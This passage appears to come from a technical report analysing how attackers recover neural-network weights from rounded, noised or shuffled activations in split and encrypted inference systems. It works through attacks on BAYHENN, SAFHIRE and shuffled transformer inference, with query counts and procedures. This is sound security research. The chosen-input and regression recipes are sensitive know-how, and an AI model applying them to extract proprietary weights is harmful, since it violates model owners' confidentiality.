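Rounding to 6 bits or more, where language models lose little accuracy, adds at most 13% to the minimum number of pairs. Between 5 and 4 bits, the extra pairs begin to outnumber the minimum, and accuracy also begins to fall steeply.

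The 8-bit count includes only 33 spare equations, which is almost no margin if some inputs resemble one another, so a sensible attacker would record several thousand more pairs. The 1% error target is also much looser than the defended model's own error at 8 bits, which is 0.008%. Matching the defended model's error takes 8,193 pairs at every bit width.

Rounding noise depends on the range of values as well as the number of bits. If a few large channels require a range of −100 to 100, rounding to 8 bits gives ordinary channels a noise variance of 0.051, and the attacker needs about 24,900 pairs. But the late layers also receive these coarse values.

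#### The uniform-error model at 2 bits

The noise variances in the table come from treating the rounding error as uniform noise. *Statistical Theory of Quantization* (Widrow, Kollár and Liu, 1996) surveys when this approximation is valid. With 2 bits, the only possible outputs are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and about 95% of values from a standard normal distribution become −1 or 1. The error is not random, since a true output of 0.1 always becomes 1.

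For Gaussian outputs, this changes the average surprisingly little. A direct calculation gives a mean squared error of 0.336, compared with 0.333 from the uniform model, and a covariance of 0.014 between the error and the true output. The required number of pairs rises from 141,000 to about 144,000.

The uniform model fails badly for channels whose spread is much smaller than the range allows for. If a channel has a standard deviation of 0.25, all its values lie well inside ±2, so each becomes −1 or 1. The mean squared error is 0.66, twice the uniform model's prediction and more than ten times the channel's variance. A regression on these outputs gives weights that are about 3.2 times too large but in the right proportions. If the channel also has an average of 1 instead of 0, practically every output is 1. The attacker then learns almost nothing about that row of weights, but the late layers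 also get almost no information from the channel.

#### Attackers can do better than least squares

Least squares doesn't use the hard limits that a rounded value puts on the true value. At 2 bits, an output of 1 means w·x lies between 0 and 2. Each pair therefore gives two inequalities on the weights, and the attacker can look for weights that satisfy all of them.

Slawski and Li (2016) compare the two approaches in *Linear signal recovery from b-bit-quantized linear measurements*. When rounding is the only distortion, the typical error of linear methods falls in proportion to 1/√n, while the best possible methods achieve 1/n. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many pairs with a linear method and ten times as many with the best possible one. For weights that are mostly zero, the method known to reach the faster rate is too slow to run. For ordinary dense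 weights, finding a solution to the inequalities is a linear program, which standard solvers can handle, but solving one with 4,096 unknowns for each row takes a lot of computation.

In Slawski and Li's experiments, linear recovery was clearly worse than more sophisticated methods when there was little noise before rounding, but competitive when there was a moderate or large amount. Rounding alone therefore gives a patient attacker more information than assumed in the table, so a defender who rounds should add some random noise first.

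### Testing the assumptions

The derivation assumed Gaussian inputs and zero-mean distortions that are independent of each other and of the inputs. Real activations and deliberate defences can violate all of these assumptions.

Correlation between the channels of the input does not matter by itself. The covariance Σ cancelled out of the formula, so strongly correlated Gaussian inputs give the same prediction error as independent ones. The shape of the distribution matters more. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* describes Gaussian inputs as the only case for which such uniform bounds on the expected error were available. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated two other cases, again with five inputs, and divided the average error by the formula's value:

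| Distribution of the inputs | 12 pairs | 27 pairs | 95 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.005 | 1.003 | 1.000 |
| Uniform (no extreme values) | 0.903 | 0.951 | 0.979 |
| Multivariate t (frequent extreme values) | 1.354 | 1.197 | 1.070 |

With five inputs, 2d + 1 is 11, so the first column is close to the point where the copy should match the defended model. Heavy tails raised the error by 35% in that column but by only 7% at 95 pairs. An attacker can offset this added error with a modest number of extra pairs.

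These simulations are far smaller than a transformer layer. The multivariate t distribution produces some input vectors that are much longer than others. Normalization in a transformer removes most of that variation, but it does not remove channels that are very large on a few tokens, and the fit could depend heavily on those tokens. Neighbouring tokens in a text also resemble each other, so 8,000 tokens from one long document provide less information than 8,000 independent pairs. Mixing many short, varied texts reduces this problem.

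#### Distortion with a non-zero average

A secure processor that rounds down instead of to the nearest value shifts every output by about half a step. The attacker can fit a constant offset along with the weights, which adds one unknown to d. They don't need to separate the offset from the layer's own bias, because the late layers receive the shifted values in the defended model too.

*Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) analyses a constant offset as a defence for models that answer queries. The attacker's copy stays wrong by the size of the offset however many queries they make, so the offset protects better than independent noise of the same size. But this error is measured against the undistorted function. The copy has no lasting error relative to the function that the late layers actually use.

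#### Systematic error and fresh noise

More generally, distortion can have a systematic part, which is the same linear function of the input every time, and a fresh random part. Let B be the average square of the systematic part and τ² the variance of the fresh part. Sudjianto and Burakov derive the error of a copy fitted to such outputs:

B + τ²d / (n − d − 1)

The systematic part of the distortion sets a minimum error that more data cannot reduce. In one of their simulations this minimum was 0.238, and the error of a model trained on the biased outputs approached it as the sample grew.

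The defended model's error is B + τ², so the copy again matches it at n = 2d + 1, however the defender divides the distortion between the two parts. With more pairs, the copy is better than the defended model as long as some of the distortion is fresh, but its error never falls below B. Moving distortion into the systematic part therefore limits how much better the copy can get. Repeating a prompt also averages out fresh noise, but a new prompt usually helps the attack more because it adds an equation too.

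#### Noise that follows a pattern

Wang and colleagues argue that defenders should make the errors on different queries depend on one another. They prove that, for smooth functions of unknown form, noise with long-lasting correlation slows an attacker more than independent noise does.

The result does not carry over well to a linear layer. If the inputs are drawn independently with mean zero and the noise is unrelated to them, correlation between the errors on different pairs slows the estimation of the constant offset but not of the weights.

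Distortion that the defender calculates from the queries is harder to dismiss. In one simulation by Wang and colleagues, the hidden function was quadratic, and the attacker fitted a polynomial, choosing its degree automatically. Their defence, Order Disguise, added errors that resembled a higher-degree polynomial, and the attacker's fit followed them. Of the five options tested, including no defence, only Order Disguise gave the attacker a larger error than it gave ordinary users. An attacker who knows that a layer is linear has no degree to choose. In another simulation, the hidden function was linear with 40 inputs, and the attacker had just 50 queries.

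A simple bound shows why such methods need scarce data. On the recorded inputs, the errors of a least-squares copy are

X(ŵ − w) = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe

The copy's errors on the recorded inputs are the projection of the distortion list e onto the space that the inputs span. A projection is never longer than the original, so the copy's average squared error on those inputs cannot exceed the average squared distortion, whatever pattern the defender chooses. On new Gaussian inputs, the limit is larger by a factor of about 1/(1 − √(d/n))². This factor is 90 for n = 50 queries and d = 40 inputs, so a well-chosen pattern can make the copy much less accurate in that case. It falls to 2.1 at n = 10d and 1.2 at n = 100d.

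With 41,000 pairs from a layer of width 4,096, even the worst possible pattern of distortion gives the copy at most about twice the defended model's error variance. A defender could avoid this bound by detecting the attacker and heavily distorting only the attacker's outputs. This is difficult in a split model because the attacker can record the pairs during ordinary use.

### Why the exact weights are harder to get than a working copy

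The formula measures errors in the output, and errors in the weights behave differently. The average covariance of the weight errors is σ²Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1). Along a direction in which the activations have variance λ, the error variance of the estimated weight is

σ² / (λ(n − d − 1))

If the activations vary little along a direction, λ is small and the recorded pairs contain little information about that weight, so the error in its estimate is large. When the copy runs, λ multiplies this error and cancels out, so every direction contributes σ²/(n − d − 1) to the prediction error. The d contributions add up to the formula.

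In the 4-bit row of the table, which uses 12,600 pairs, a typical weight is about 0.016 if most directions have variance 1. The typical error in those directions is 0.0016, a tenth of a typical weight. In a direction with variance 0.0001, the typical error is 0.16, ten times a typical weight, so the estimate there is useless even though the prediction error is still 1%. Making it as precise as the others would take 10,000 times as many excess pairs, about 85 million, or nearly four months of recording at 8.44 tokens a second.

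Attackers usually discard the directions in which their inputs vary least. Li and colleagues, whose inputs were nearly identical, discarded every direction in which the spread of the inputs was less than one ten-millionth of the largest spread. For one layer of the small language model Pythia-70m, this gave an average weight difference of 0.0153. A stricter cutoff of one hundred-thousandth gave 0.0174 because it removed useful directions, and a looser one of one billionth gave 0.0183 because it admitted too much numerical error. That error came from limited numerical precision, but deliberate distortion creates the same trade-off.

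Poorly estimated directions become a problem when the attacker uses the copy on a new kind of input. Suppose a direction has variance 0.0001 in the recorded texts and variance 1 in computer code. In the 4-bit example, that one direction raises the copy's error on code from 1% to about 3.4%. The attacker can avoid this by recording the kinds of text they plan to use the copy on.

An owner who tampers with the inputs can also send vectors that are large in a rarely used direction. Making an input 100 times as large reduces the relative noise variance 10,000-fold. Clipping the outputs to a fixed range or normalizing the inputs as they enter the shielded part limits this attack.

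### Releasing only the sign of each output

The coarsest possible rounding releases one bit, the sign of w·x. For Gaussian inputs, a linear fit to these −1 or 1 values still recovers the direction of the weights. Slawski and Li credit the statistician David Brillinger with the first proof of this.

Let w have length 1, and let the inputs have the same variance in every direction. Split each input into a part along w and a part at right angles to it. For Gaussian inputs the two parts are independent, and the output depends only on the part along w. If the attacker multiplies each input by its output and averages the results, the part at right angles averages to zero. What remains points along w:

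average of x·f(w·x) = μw, where μ = average of g·f(g)

Here f is the rounding function and g is a standard normal variable. For the sign function, μ is √(2/π), or about 0.80. If the true row is (0.6, 0.8), the average tends to about (0.48, 0.64), which has the right proportions but is too short.

Plan and Vershynin (2015), in *The generalized Lasso with non-linear observations*, extend this to least squares and to correlated Gaussian inputs whose covariance nobody knows in advance. They rewrite the distorted output as

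f(w·x) = μ(w·x) + z

The remainder z is uncorrelated with the inputs even though it depends on them, and its variance is the average of f(g)² minus μ². For the sign function this is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. Dividing by μ² to correct the scale gives an effective noise variance of 0.57. By the earlier formula, recovering a layer with 4,096 inputs to an error of 1% takes about 238,000 pairs, or under eight hours of recording. This is 1.7 times the number for 2 bits with a range of −4 to 4. At 1% error, the copy's outputs have the wrong sign about 3% of the time.

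Slawski and Li found that going from 4 bits to 3 raised the error of their simpler estimator, which only averages products of inputs and outputs, by 1.3%. Going from 3 to 2 raised it by 4.6%, and from 2 to 1 by 17.8%, with the rounding levels placed optimally at each width. Least squares benefits more from extra bits because its error disappears as the rounding becomes finer, while the simpler estimator's does not.

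#### The missing scale

Doubling all the weights in a row does not change any sign, so an attacker cannot recover the length of w from one-bit outputs alone. This does not matter for a functional copy, since the late layers receive only signs, which are the same at any scale.

With 2-bit outputs, the length of the weight vector is easy to find. If the boundary between the inner and outer cells is at 2 and 68% of the outputs fall in the inner cells, the outputs have a standard deviation of about 2. For one-bit outputs, *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation* (2014) describes a method that recovers both the length and the direction when known shifts are added to the sum before its sign is taken. A defender who adds offsets that the attacker can predict could therefore reveal the length.

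#### Flipping signs at random

The secure hardware could also flip each sign with some probability p, which multiplies μ by 1 − 2p. The attacker then needs about 2.5 times as many excess pairs at p = 0.1 and about 9 times as many at p = 0.25. The regression breaks down only at p = 0.5, where the output is pure noise. Wang and colleagues reach a similar result for linear classifiers that return only a label. Their analysis allows any learning method. If the service flips fewer than half of the labels, the attacker's error still shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the same rate as with no defence.

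#### When regression on signs fails

The proof depends on Gaussian inputs. If every input entry is −1 or 1 instead, the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) give the same sign on every input, because the first entry always outweighs half of the second. No amount of data can then distinguish the two rows. *One-bit compressed sensing with non-Gaussian measurements* (2012) shows that recovering weights from signs is impossible when inputs are ±1 and the weights are extremely sparse, but possible when the weights are less sparse.

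Trained layers usually spread their weights over many inputs, which is the favourable case. But a channel a hundred times larger than the rest may decide the sign on nearly every token and hide the weights on the other channels. The late layers would then also receive little beyond the sign of that channel.

Regression also fails when μ is zero. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) gives an equivalent condition for the linear estimator to work and describes it as a minimum signal strength. An output that shows only the size of w·x, without its sign, violates the condition because positive and negative inputs cancel in the average. An attacker can get around this by looking for the direction in which the inputs vary most when the output is large. Few networks could work without the signs anyway.

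### Noise added to the inputs

The secure hardware can also add a hidden random vector u to x after x enters the enclave, and compute W(x + u). The output is Wx + Wu, where Wu is output noise that averages to zero. This noise does not bias the attacker's estimate if u is independent of x. Because the attacker knows the x they sent, the earlier formula applies.

To bias the estimate, the hidden noise has to depend on the input. Grana (2020), in *Perturbing Inputs to Prevent Model Stealing*, proposes a rule that replaces x with

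x + γ(x + λε)

where γ and λ are constants and ε is a standard normal variable. For a model with a single weight β, a regression then tends to (1 + γ)β instead of β, even with unlimited data. The price is an error of variance (βγ)²(Var(x) + λ²) in the output. With β = 1, Var(x) = 1, γ = 0.1 and λ = 0, the attacker's weight is off by 10%, and the output error is 1% of the signal variance.

When inputs are correlated, the defender can bias the weights by the same amount with less output error. Suppose two inputs each have variance 1 and weight 1, and their correlation is 0.99. If the defender raises one weight by 50% and lowers the other by 50%, the errors nearly cancel, and the output error is only 0.13% of the signal variance. The two inputs rarely differ by much, so opposite changes to their weights barely affect the output. For the same reason, an attacker has trouble estimating the difference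 between the weights.

Grana aims to hide the true weights and acknowledges that with enough queries the attacker can approximate the perturbed model. In a split model, the late layers receive the perturbed model's outputs, so the bias protects against exact weight recovery but not against a functional copy. An attacker who knows λ can also remove the bias. The outputs scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of βγλ. Dividing this by λ and subtracting the result from the fitted slope gives β. With γ = 0.1 and λ = 1, a slope of 1.1 minus a scatter of 0.1 gives the true weight of 1. Grana suggests that a defender would randomize both γ and λ to prevent this.

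Noise that is independent of the true input biases the regression when the attacker sees the noisy input and the enclave computes on the clean one. This requires the clean value to come from inside the enclave, so it cannot happen where data first enters. With noise of variance 0.1, a regression shrinks the weight to 91% of its true value in a direction where the input has variance 1, and to 9% where the input has variance 0.01. An attacker who knows the noise variance can subtract it from the measured covariance of the inputs and remove most of the bias, given enough data.

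### Distortion that is a fixed function of the input

Rounding, constant offsets and Grana's rule with λ = 0 are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. The defended layer is then a different function from the original, and the attacker can copy that function. To copy rounding, they fit the weights and round the results in the same way. The regression already fits any offset or change to the weights.

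Noise that the enclave generates from the input with a secret key is also deterministic. An attacker cannot reproduce it but does not need to, because different inputs receive unrelated errors, which affect the regression in the same way as fresh noise. So 2d + 1 pairs still give a copy as accurate as the defended model.

A defender could also add a hidden nonlinear function q(x) to the output. If q(x) only adds error to the late layers' input, the attacker can leave it out and get a more accurate copy. If the developer has trained the late layers to rely on q(x), a linear copy will work badly, but q(x) is then another hidden layer rather than distortion, and the attacker has to train a substitute for it.

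## Can added noise make weight recovery as hard as breaking a cipher?

An attacker can average away tolerable noise with a modest number of extra pairs. Noise doesn't protect weights the way it protects some encryption schemes, although some designers of private inference systems have argued that it does. Those schemes rely on the difficulty of solving noisy linear equations that wrap around at a fixed number, and the equations an attacker collects from a neural network don't wrap around.

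### Noisy equations that wrap around

Cryptographers call the problem learning with errors (LWE), and the computer scientist Oded Regev introduced it in 2005. The secret is a list s of n whole numbers from 0 to q − 1. Each sample consists of a random list a, also made of whole numbers from 0 to q − 1, and the value

b = a·s + e mod q

Here e is a small random error, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by q. The task is to find s from many samples.

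Suppose there is a single unknown, s = 5, with q = 17, inputs 3, 7 and 10, and errors 1, 1 and −1. Without the remainder step, the outputs are 16, 36 and 49, about five times the inputs. With it, they are 16, 2 and 15, which are no longer roughly proportional to the inputs. A solver can still try all 17 candidates and find that only 5 comes within 1 of every output, but with 500 unknowns there are 17^500 candidates.

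Least squares fails on these equations because a nearly correct guess fits no better than a random one. If a guess for s is off by 1 in one entry and right everywhere else, its predictions miss by the matching entry of a, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to q − 1. Without the wrap-around, the fit would improve steadily as the guess approached s. Eliminating the unknowns one at a time also fails, because each step multiplies the errors and adds them together, and they soon cover the whole range from 0 to q − 1.

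Regev proved that, for suitable q and error sizes, solving LWE is at least as hard as the worst cases of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of modern lattice cryptography relies on this result. Cryptographers also use a variant, learning with rounding, that hides the low digits of each sum instead of adding an error. This variant also depends on the wrap-around.

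### BAYHENN's appeal to LWE

*BAYHENN* (Xie, Wu and Sun, 2019) relies on LWE to protect a neural network that runs on a server. Homomorphic encryption keeps the client's inputs private by letting the server compute on the data without decrypting it. This encryption handles linear layers well but nonlinear functions badly, so the client computes the nonlinear functions itself. The client therefore sees the input and output of every linear layer, as the owner of a split device does.

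To protect the weights, the server uses a Bayesian neural network, which stores a normal distribution for each weight instead of a single number. Training sets the mean and variance of each distribution.

1. The server draws several complete sets of weights from the distributions. Xie and colleagues used four sets for digit recognition.
2. The client encrypts its input and sends it to the server.
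3. The server applies the first layer once with each set of weights and returns the encrypted outputs.
4. The client decrypts the outputs, applies the nonlinear function to each, encrypts the results and sends them back for the next layer.
5. After the last layer, the client averages the answers from the different sets and takes the highest score.

The random weights barely reduce accuracy. The table compares BAYHENN with GAZELLE, a system that runs the ordinary network and hides the intermediate values with heavier cryptography.

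| Task | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, BAYHENN | Time, GAZELLE | Time, BAYHENN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.05% | 98.93% | 6.29 s | 1.36 s |
| Breast cancer tissue images | 83.58% | 83.36% | 21.64 s | 4.17 s |

The drop in accuracy on MNIST is 12 images out of 10,000. The tissue test is easier than it looks, because about 72% of the images in the data set show no cancer, so a program that always answered "no cancer" would score about 72%.

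Xie and colleagues argued that the client could not solve for the exact weights because solving noisy linear equations is as hard as solving lattice problems. They therefore allowed unlimited queries, whereas an earlier system that divided the work the same way had to restrict each client. However, Regev's proof of this hardness covers equations modulo q. BAYHENN's encryption uses modular arithmetic internally, but it has to return correct layer outputs, so the client ends up with ordinary numbers plus noise. The noise also cannot be large, because it causes only 12 more errors per 10,000 images.

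### How a client recovers the weights

*Learning Model with Error* (Wong, Ma and colleagues, 2020) refuted BAYHENN's security claim with a theoretical analysis and experiments. The paper defines a security game for two kinds of client, a semi-honest one that only watches and a malicious one that can send any values. The semi-honest attack recovers all the parameters of a single-layer BAYHENN. For deeper networks, a client can recover a model as good as the Bayesian network if it is malicious or makes more queries.

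This is possible because of how the protocol works. Let M be the table of mean weights in one layer. Each drawn table is M plus random deviations that average zero, so the output for an input x is Mx plus noise that averages zero. The client can therefore recover M by regressing the outputs on the inputs. The variance of the noise in an output entry is the sum of each weight's variance times the square of its input. This is linear in the weight variances, so the client can estimate them with a second regression, fitting the squared residuals of the first to the squared inputs.

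A malicious client can also get a copy without averaging. If it sends an input that is 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere, each of the four outputs is one column of a drawn weight table (leaving out the biases). Because the server draws every weight independently, the client can combine columns from different queries into four complete tables with the same distribution as the server's own. The copy is as accurate as the service. In the usual version of LeNet-5, the network that Xie and colleagues used for digits, the widest fully connected layer has 400 inputs, so covering it at 1.36 seconds a query takes about nine minutes. The client supplies the input to every layer, so it can probe all the layers in the same queries.

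Convolutional layers, which apply one small table of weights (a kernel) at every position in an image, are even easier to recover. A kernel in LeNet-5's first layer has 25 weights and a bias, and it fits at 576 positions in a 28-by-28 image. The server draws the kernel once per pass, so one image gives 576 noise-free equations with the same 26 unknowns. If the image's pixels vary enough, the client can solve for the drawn kernel exactly.

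### Learning with errors without the remainder

Bootle, Delaplace and colleagues (2018) had already analysed noisy equations over ordinary whole numbers, a problem they call integer LWE, in *LWE Without Modular Reduction and Improved Side-Channel Attacks Against BLISS*. The secret is still a list of d whole numbers and each sample is a·s + e, but there is no remainder step.

Bootle and colleagues came to it through a similar mistake in earlier research on BLISS, a digital signature scheme. A device that signs with BLISS leaks information about the secret key through its power use or electromagnetic emissions, and part of the leak is a noisy linear function of the key. Earlier researchers had noticed this but thought that using it would amount to solving something like LWE. They used a different, quadratic leak instead, which worked on only about 7% of keys and took over a month of processor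 time. Bootle and colleagues pointed out that the noisy equations contained no remainder step and solved them by least squares. In simulations, their attack worked on every key and took minutes, but it needed more recordings of the device, around 20,000 instead of 512 for one common version of the scheme.

Their analysis gives limits in both directions. Let σa be the standard deviation of the input entries and σe that of the noise. Suppose the attacker is choosing between two candidate secrets that differ by 1 in one entry. The outputs differ by one input entry, typically about σa, and this difference is hard to see behind noise of size σe. The evidence from n samples grows in proportion to √n·σa/σe, so the attacker needs at least on the order of

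(σe/σa)²

samples, whatever method they use. Least squares comes close to this limit. It recovers the secret with high probability once the number of samples exceeds both a constant times d and a constant times (σe/σa)² log d. The first condition ensures that the inputs cover every direction. The logarithm in the second appears because all d entries have to be right at once. The noise can be much larger than the outputs, and the attack still works with enough samples.

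#### How much noise would bring the difficulty back

According to Bootle and colleagues, the problem becomes hard again only when the noise is superpolynomially larger than the inputs, meaning that the ratio grows faster than any fixed power of d. In LWE, a modest number of samples determines the secret, and the difficulty is the time needed to find it. With huge noise and no remainder step, the problem is hard because the samples contain too little information. The late layers of a split network receive the same samples and have no key to remove the noise.

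A year of recording at 8.44 tokens a second gives about 266 million pairs. If the defender wants the copy of a layer with 4,096 inputs to be useless after that year, with an error as large as the outputs themselves, the least-squares formula gives a required noise standard deviation about 255 times that of the outputs. The true values would then account for about one part in 65,000 of the variance that reaches the late layers, and each entry would have the right sign 50.1% of the time.

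Cipher designers aim to make attacks take about 2^128 steps. Forcing an attacker to collect 2^128 pairs would require noise about 3 × 10^17 times as large as the outputs. A standard 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven significant digits, so adding that much noise to an output would erase the output.

### Putting the remainder back

A designer could instead wrap the outputs. Zhang, Zheng and Bao (2025), in *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model*, propose this for a server that keeps a small table A of private fine-tuning weights while the client runs the public base model. The server returns

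y = (x + s)A + E mod q

where s is a secret vector that stays fixed and E is fresh noise. The developer retrains the network to work with the wrapped values. The security proof relies on a version of LWE with real numbers, and it requires s to be at least 2√m times as long as q, where m is the number of inputs. For 4,096 inputs that is 128q. Zhang, Zheng and Bao acknowledge that training may not succeed with such settings on every task, and that the security of looser settings needs more study.

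The proof also assumes random inputs, but a client can choose its own. Suppose q is 10, a weight is 2.3, and the secret offset sA is 7.9. An input of 0 returns 7.9, and an input of 1 gives 10.2, which wraps to 0.2. Subtracting the first output from the second gives −7.7, and adding 10 gives the weight, 2.3. The fixed offset cancels whatever its size. Fresh noise makes each result inexact, but the client can repeat the queries and average the differences. If a weight is so large that the difference wraps, the client can use a smaller input, such as 0.1.

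An attacker who can choose the inputs can solve noisy equations modulo a number in much more general cases. Ozer and Yun (2026) explain this in *Privacy*, a set of MIT lecture notes, for equations modulo 2, where the noise flips each output bit with probability p. If the attacker sees only random inputs, the fastest known method takes about 2^(n/log n) steps for a secret of n bits, which is out of reach for large n. An attacker who can choose inputs sends a random list of bits, then the same list with one entry flipped. The two outputs differ exactly when the secret has a 1 in that position, unless the noise flipped only one of them. The attacker recovers each entry of the secret by repeating this with new lists and taking the majority result.

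With 4,096 unknowns and p = 0.1, a single comparison gives the attacker the wrong answer 18% of the time. Making 41 comparisons per entry, about 336,000 queries in all, recovers the whole secret with probability above 90%. LWE therefore needs random inputs as well as the remainder step. A device owner can remove that randomness by tampering with the inputs, and ordinary activations are not uniformly random anyway. Modular arithmetic does hide values when the secure hardware adds a fresh secret mask to each one and subtracts it later, but unlike added noise, the mask can be removed without leaving any distortion.

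### Recovering whole-number weights exactly

Many deployed models store their weights as small whole numbers multiplied by a scale. An attacker who knows this can round each regression estimate to the nearest whole number, and every estimate that was off by less than 0.5 becomes exactly right.

Consider a layer with 4,096 independent inputs of variance 1 and 4-bit weights, which are whole numbers from −8 to 7, with a standard deviation of 3. Each output has variance 4,096 × 9 = 36,864, or a standard deviation of 192. Suppose the secure hardware rounds outputs to 4 bits over a range of four standard deviations on each side, from −768 to 768. The step is 1,536/16 = 96, and the rounding error has variance 96²/12 = 768. With independent inputs of variance 1, the error in each estimated weight has variance

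768 / (n − 4,097)

Rounding gives the wrong answer when this error exceeds 0.5. If the attacker wants 0.5 to be four standard deviations, the variance must be 1/64, which takes 49,152 excess pairs, or 53,249 in total. About 0.006% of the weights are then wrong, roughly one for every four rows. The number of wrong weights falls quickly with more data:

| Standard deviations in 0.5 | Pairs | Recording time | Wrong weights in a 4,096 × 4,096 table |
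|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31,745 | 1.0 hours | 45,000 |
| 4 | 53,249 | 1.8 hours | 1,060 |
| 5 | 80,897 | 2.7 hours | 10 |
| 6 | 114,689 | 3.8 hours | probably none |

The wrong weights are nearly always off by 1, so even the copy in the second row is almost perfect. The attacker also needs the scale. If the developer does not publish it, the attacker can infer it from the estimates, which cluster around evenly spaced values.

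The guarantee that Bootle and colleagues proved would require much more data, about 9.2 million pairs for Gaussian inputs, or 13 days of recording. They attribute the large constant to a general lemma they used, and their simulations succeeded with far fewer samples than the theorem requires.

Correlated inputs make exact recovery much slower, although they don't make it harder to build a functional copy. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, the error variance of their estimated weights is 50 times larger, and reaching four standard deviations takes about 2.5 million pairs, or 3.4 days. Exact recovery also takes longer when the weights are more finely spaced. 8-bit weights are spaced 16 times as finely relative to their spread, so the attacker needs 256 times as many excess pairs, or about 17 days of recording. Weights stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers are too finely spaced for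 exact recovery to be practical this way.

#### When the outputs are on a grid too

Whole numbers in the outputs can help an attacker even more. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an attack on a family of encrypted inference systems in which the client sees each linear layer's output in a secret order, with a little noise from the encryption. The security argument for SAFHIRE, the main target, was that the noise and the shuffling together protect the weights. But the true outputs are all multiples of a known step, and decryption works only if the noise is smaller than half that step. Rounding to the nearest multiple therefore removes the noise completely.

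The client sends an all-zero input, then one input for each position with a 1 there and 0 elsewhere, which takes d + 1 queries for a layer with d inputs. Each answer to an input with a 1 reveals the exact values in one column of weights, shifted by the bias if there is one. The shuffling hides only their order. Kim and Lee ran the attack on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, through the encryption software that SAFHIRE uses. They recovered these values for all 21 convolutional layers without error, using 5,712 queries. The attack also had no errors in simulations on eight larger image classifiers.

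Kim and Lee then tested whether the server could stop the attack by adding more noise. The attacker used the weights recovered from the first layer to try to tell which of 20 separately trained copies of ResNet-20 was running. With noise up to 100 times the half-step limit, the attacker identified all 20, and the classifier's accuracy stayed at 82.2%. At 1,000 times the limit, the attacker identified only one of the 20, no better than guessing, but accuracy fell to 59.0%. Kim and Lee tested no noise level in between. They measured accuracy on 200 images, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 3 points.

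The test also makes the defence look stronger than it is, because the attacker did not average repeated answers. If the noise is fresh each time and the order stays fixed during a session, averaging 100 repeats of each query would cut noise of 1,000 times the limit to the equivalent of 100 times, a level at which the attacker identified every model. This would take 2,800 queries for the first layer.

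## What happened when researchers recovered weights through rounded activations?

Li and colleagues rebuilt two small language models from rounded activations by regression. The rounding was very fine, keeping 14, 16 or 18 binary digits after the point, or 17, 19 or 21 bits per value on a range of −4 to 4. Rounding to 8 bits over the same range gives a step 512 times as large as the coarsest of these. The experiment shows how well a regression attack works with real activations and imperfect data, but it does not test distortion strong enough to reduce the models' accuracy.

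### Undoing the shuffle

In the systems that Li and colleagues attacked, as in BAYHENN, the server keeps the weights and the client computes the nonlinear functions. This makes inference tens of times faster than running the whole model under encryption, where nonlinear functions cause 75 to 90% of the delay. Because the client sees the input and output of every linear layer, the server first shuffles the entries of each vector, using a new random order for every query. The client still computes the correct values because GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, treats each entry separately, and normalization and softmax give each entry the same value in any order. A vector with 100 entries has more than 10^157 possible orders, too many to guess.

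The attack relies on a side effect of the rounding. Multiplying two numbers with 18 fractional bits gives a result with 36, which the protocol has to cut back to 18. The usual cryptographic methods for this step make random errors of one unit in the last place. If the client sends the same prompt twice, it gets almost the same activations both times, but in different orders.

Suppose an activation is (0.52, −1.30, 0.07). The client receives it as (0.07, 0.52, −1.30) on one run and as (−1.3001, 0.0701, 0.5199) on the next. Pairing each value with its nearest counterpart reorders the second vector as (0.0701, 0.5199, −1.3001), matching the order of the first. The client still doesn't know the original order, but it can put thousands of vectors into one common order. Li and colleagues chose the pairing with the smallest total squared difference. When the entries are single numbers, sorting both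 vectors gives the same pairing.

They counted mismatched entries at the inputs and outputs of two layers in each model, eight vectors with 12,800 entries in all:

| Fractional bits | Step | Mismatched entries | Share in the worst vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.000061 | 162 | 2.5% |
| 16 | 0.000015 | 37 | 0.5% |
| 18 | 0.0000038 | 15 | 0.5% |

Fewer than 2% of entries were mismatched in every vector except two, both from Pythia-70m at 14 bits. A mismatch happens when the gap between two entries is smaller than the random errors. Removing two bits makes the errors four times as large, which fits the rise from 37 mismatches to 162. The mismatched entries are nearly equal, so swapping them changes the vector very little.

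Much stronger distortion would probably stop this matching. If 768 entries are spread over a range of 8, neighbouring values are about 0.01 apart on average, so random noise the size of a typical 8-bit rounding error (0.009) would scramble most of the pairs. Rounding to 8 bits without adding noise would also hinder the attacker, because it would nearly always remove the small random errors. Thousands of repeats would then return the same vector and supply only one useful equation. Li and colleagues suggest noise as a defence but did not test it. They expect it to help only partly, because the need to preserve accuracy limits how much can be added.

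Neither obstacle does much to protect the weights in a split model. The device's owner sees the boundary activations in the correct order, so there is nothing to match, and can use a different prompt each time.

Kim and Lee's attack on SAFHIRE, in which the client chooses the activations it sends, worked without error in simulations at 4, 8 and 12 bits. It also worked on the 37 linear layers of ViT-B/16, an image transformer with 86 million parameters. Coarse precision didn't protect these models because their weights lay on the same grid as the outputs, so rounding the outputs lost no information. Rounding outputs more coarsely than the weights does destroy information.

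### Solving for the weights from one repeated prompt

Once the vectors share a common order, the client puts a layer's inputs into a matrix X and its outputs into a matrix Y, then solves Y = XW for the weights W. The unknown shuffle reorders the rows and columns of the solution. This doesn't change what the copied model computes, because each layer's outputs have the same order as the next layer's inputs, so the two reorderings cancel.

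Each query produces one vector at every layer, so one set of recordings is enough for the whole model. Li and colleagues used 32,768 queries for Pythia-70m and about 49,000 for GPT-2.

They needed far more recordings than the minimum because all the recordings came from the same prompt. Each input is the same large vector plus a tiny random difference, and only the differences carry information about most of the weights. The singular values of X measure how much the recordings spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. One is very large, for the common vector, and the others are small. Solving for W divides by the singular values, so small errors become large in directions where the singular value is tiny. Li and colleagues therefore used the cut-off described earlier, which discards the directions with the smallest singular values.

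The average weight error mostly stayed below 0.01, but it was larger for matrices with more inputs. For the second matrix in GPT-2's feed-forward blocks, which has 3,072 inputs, the error ranged from 0.021 to 0.077 across the 12 layers. These are absolute differences, so they don't show how large the errors are relative to the weights.

#### Why coarser rounding sometimes helped the attacker

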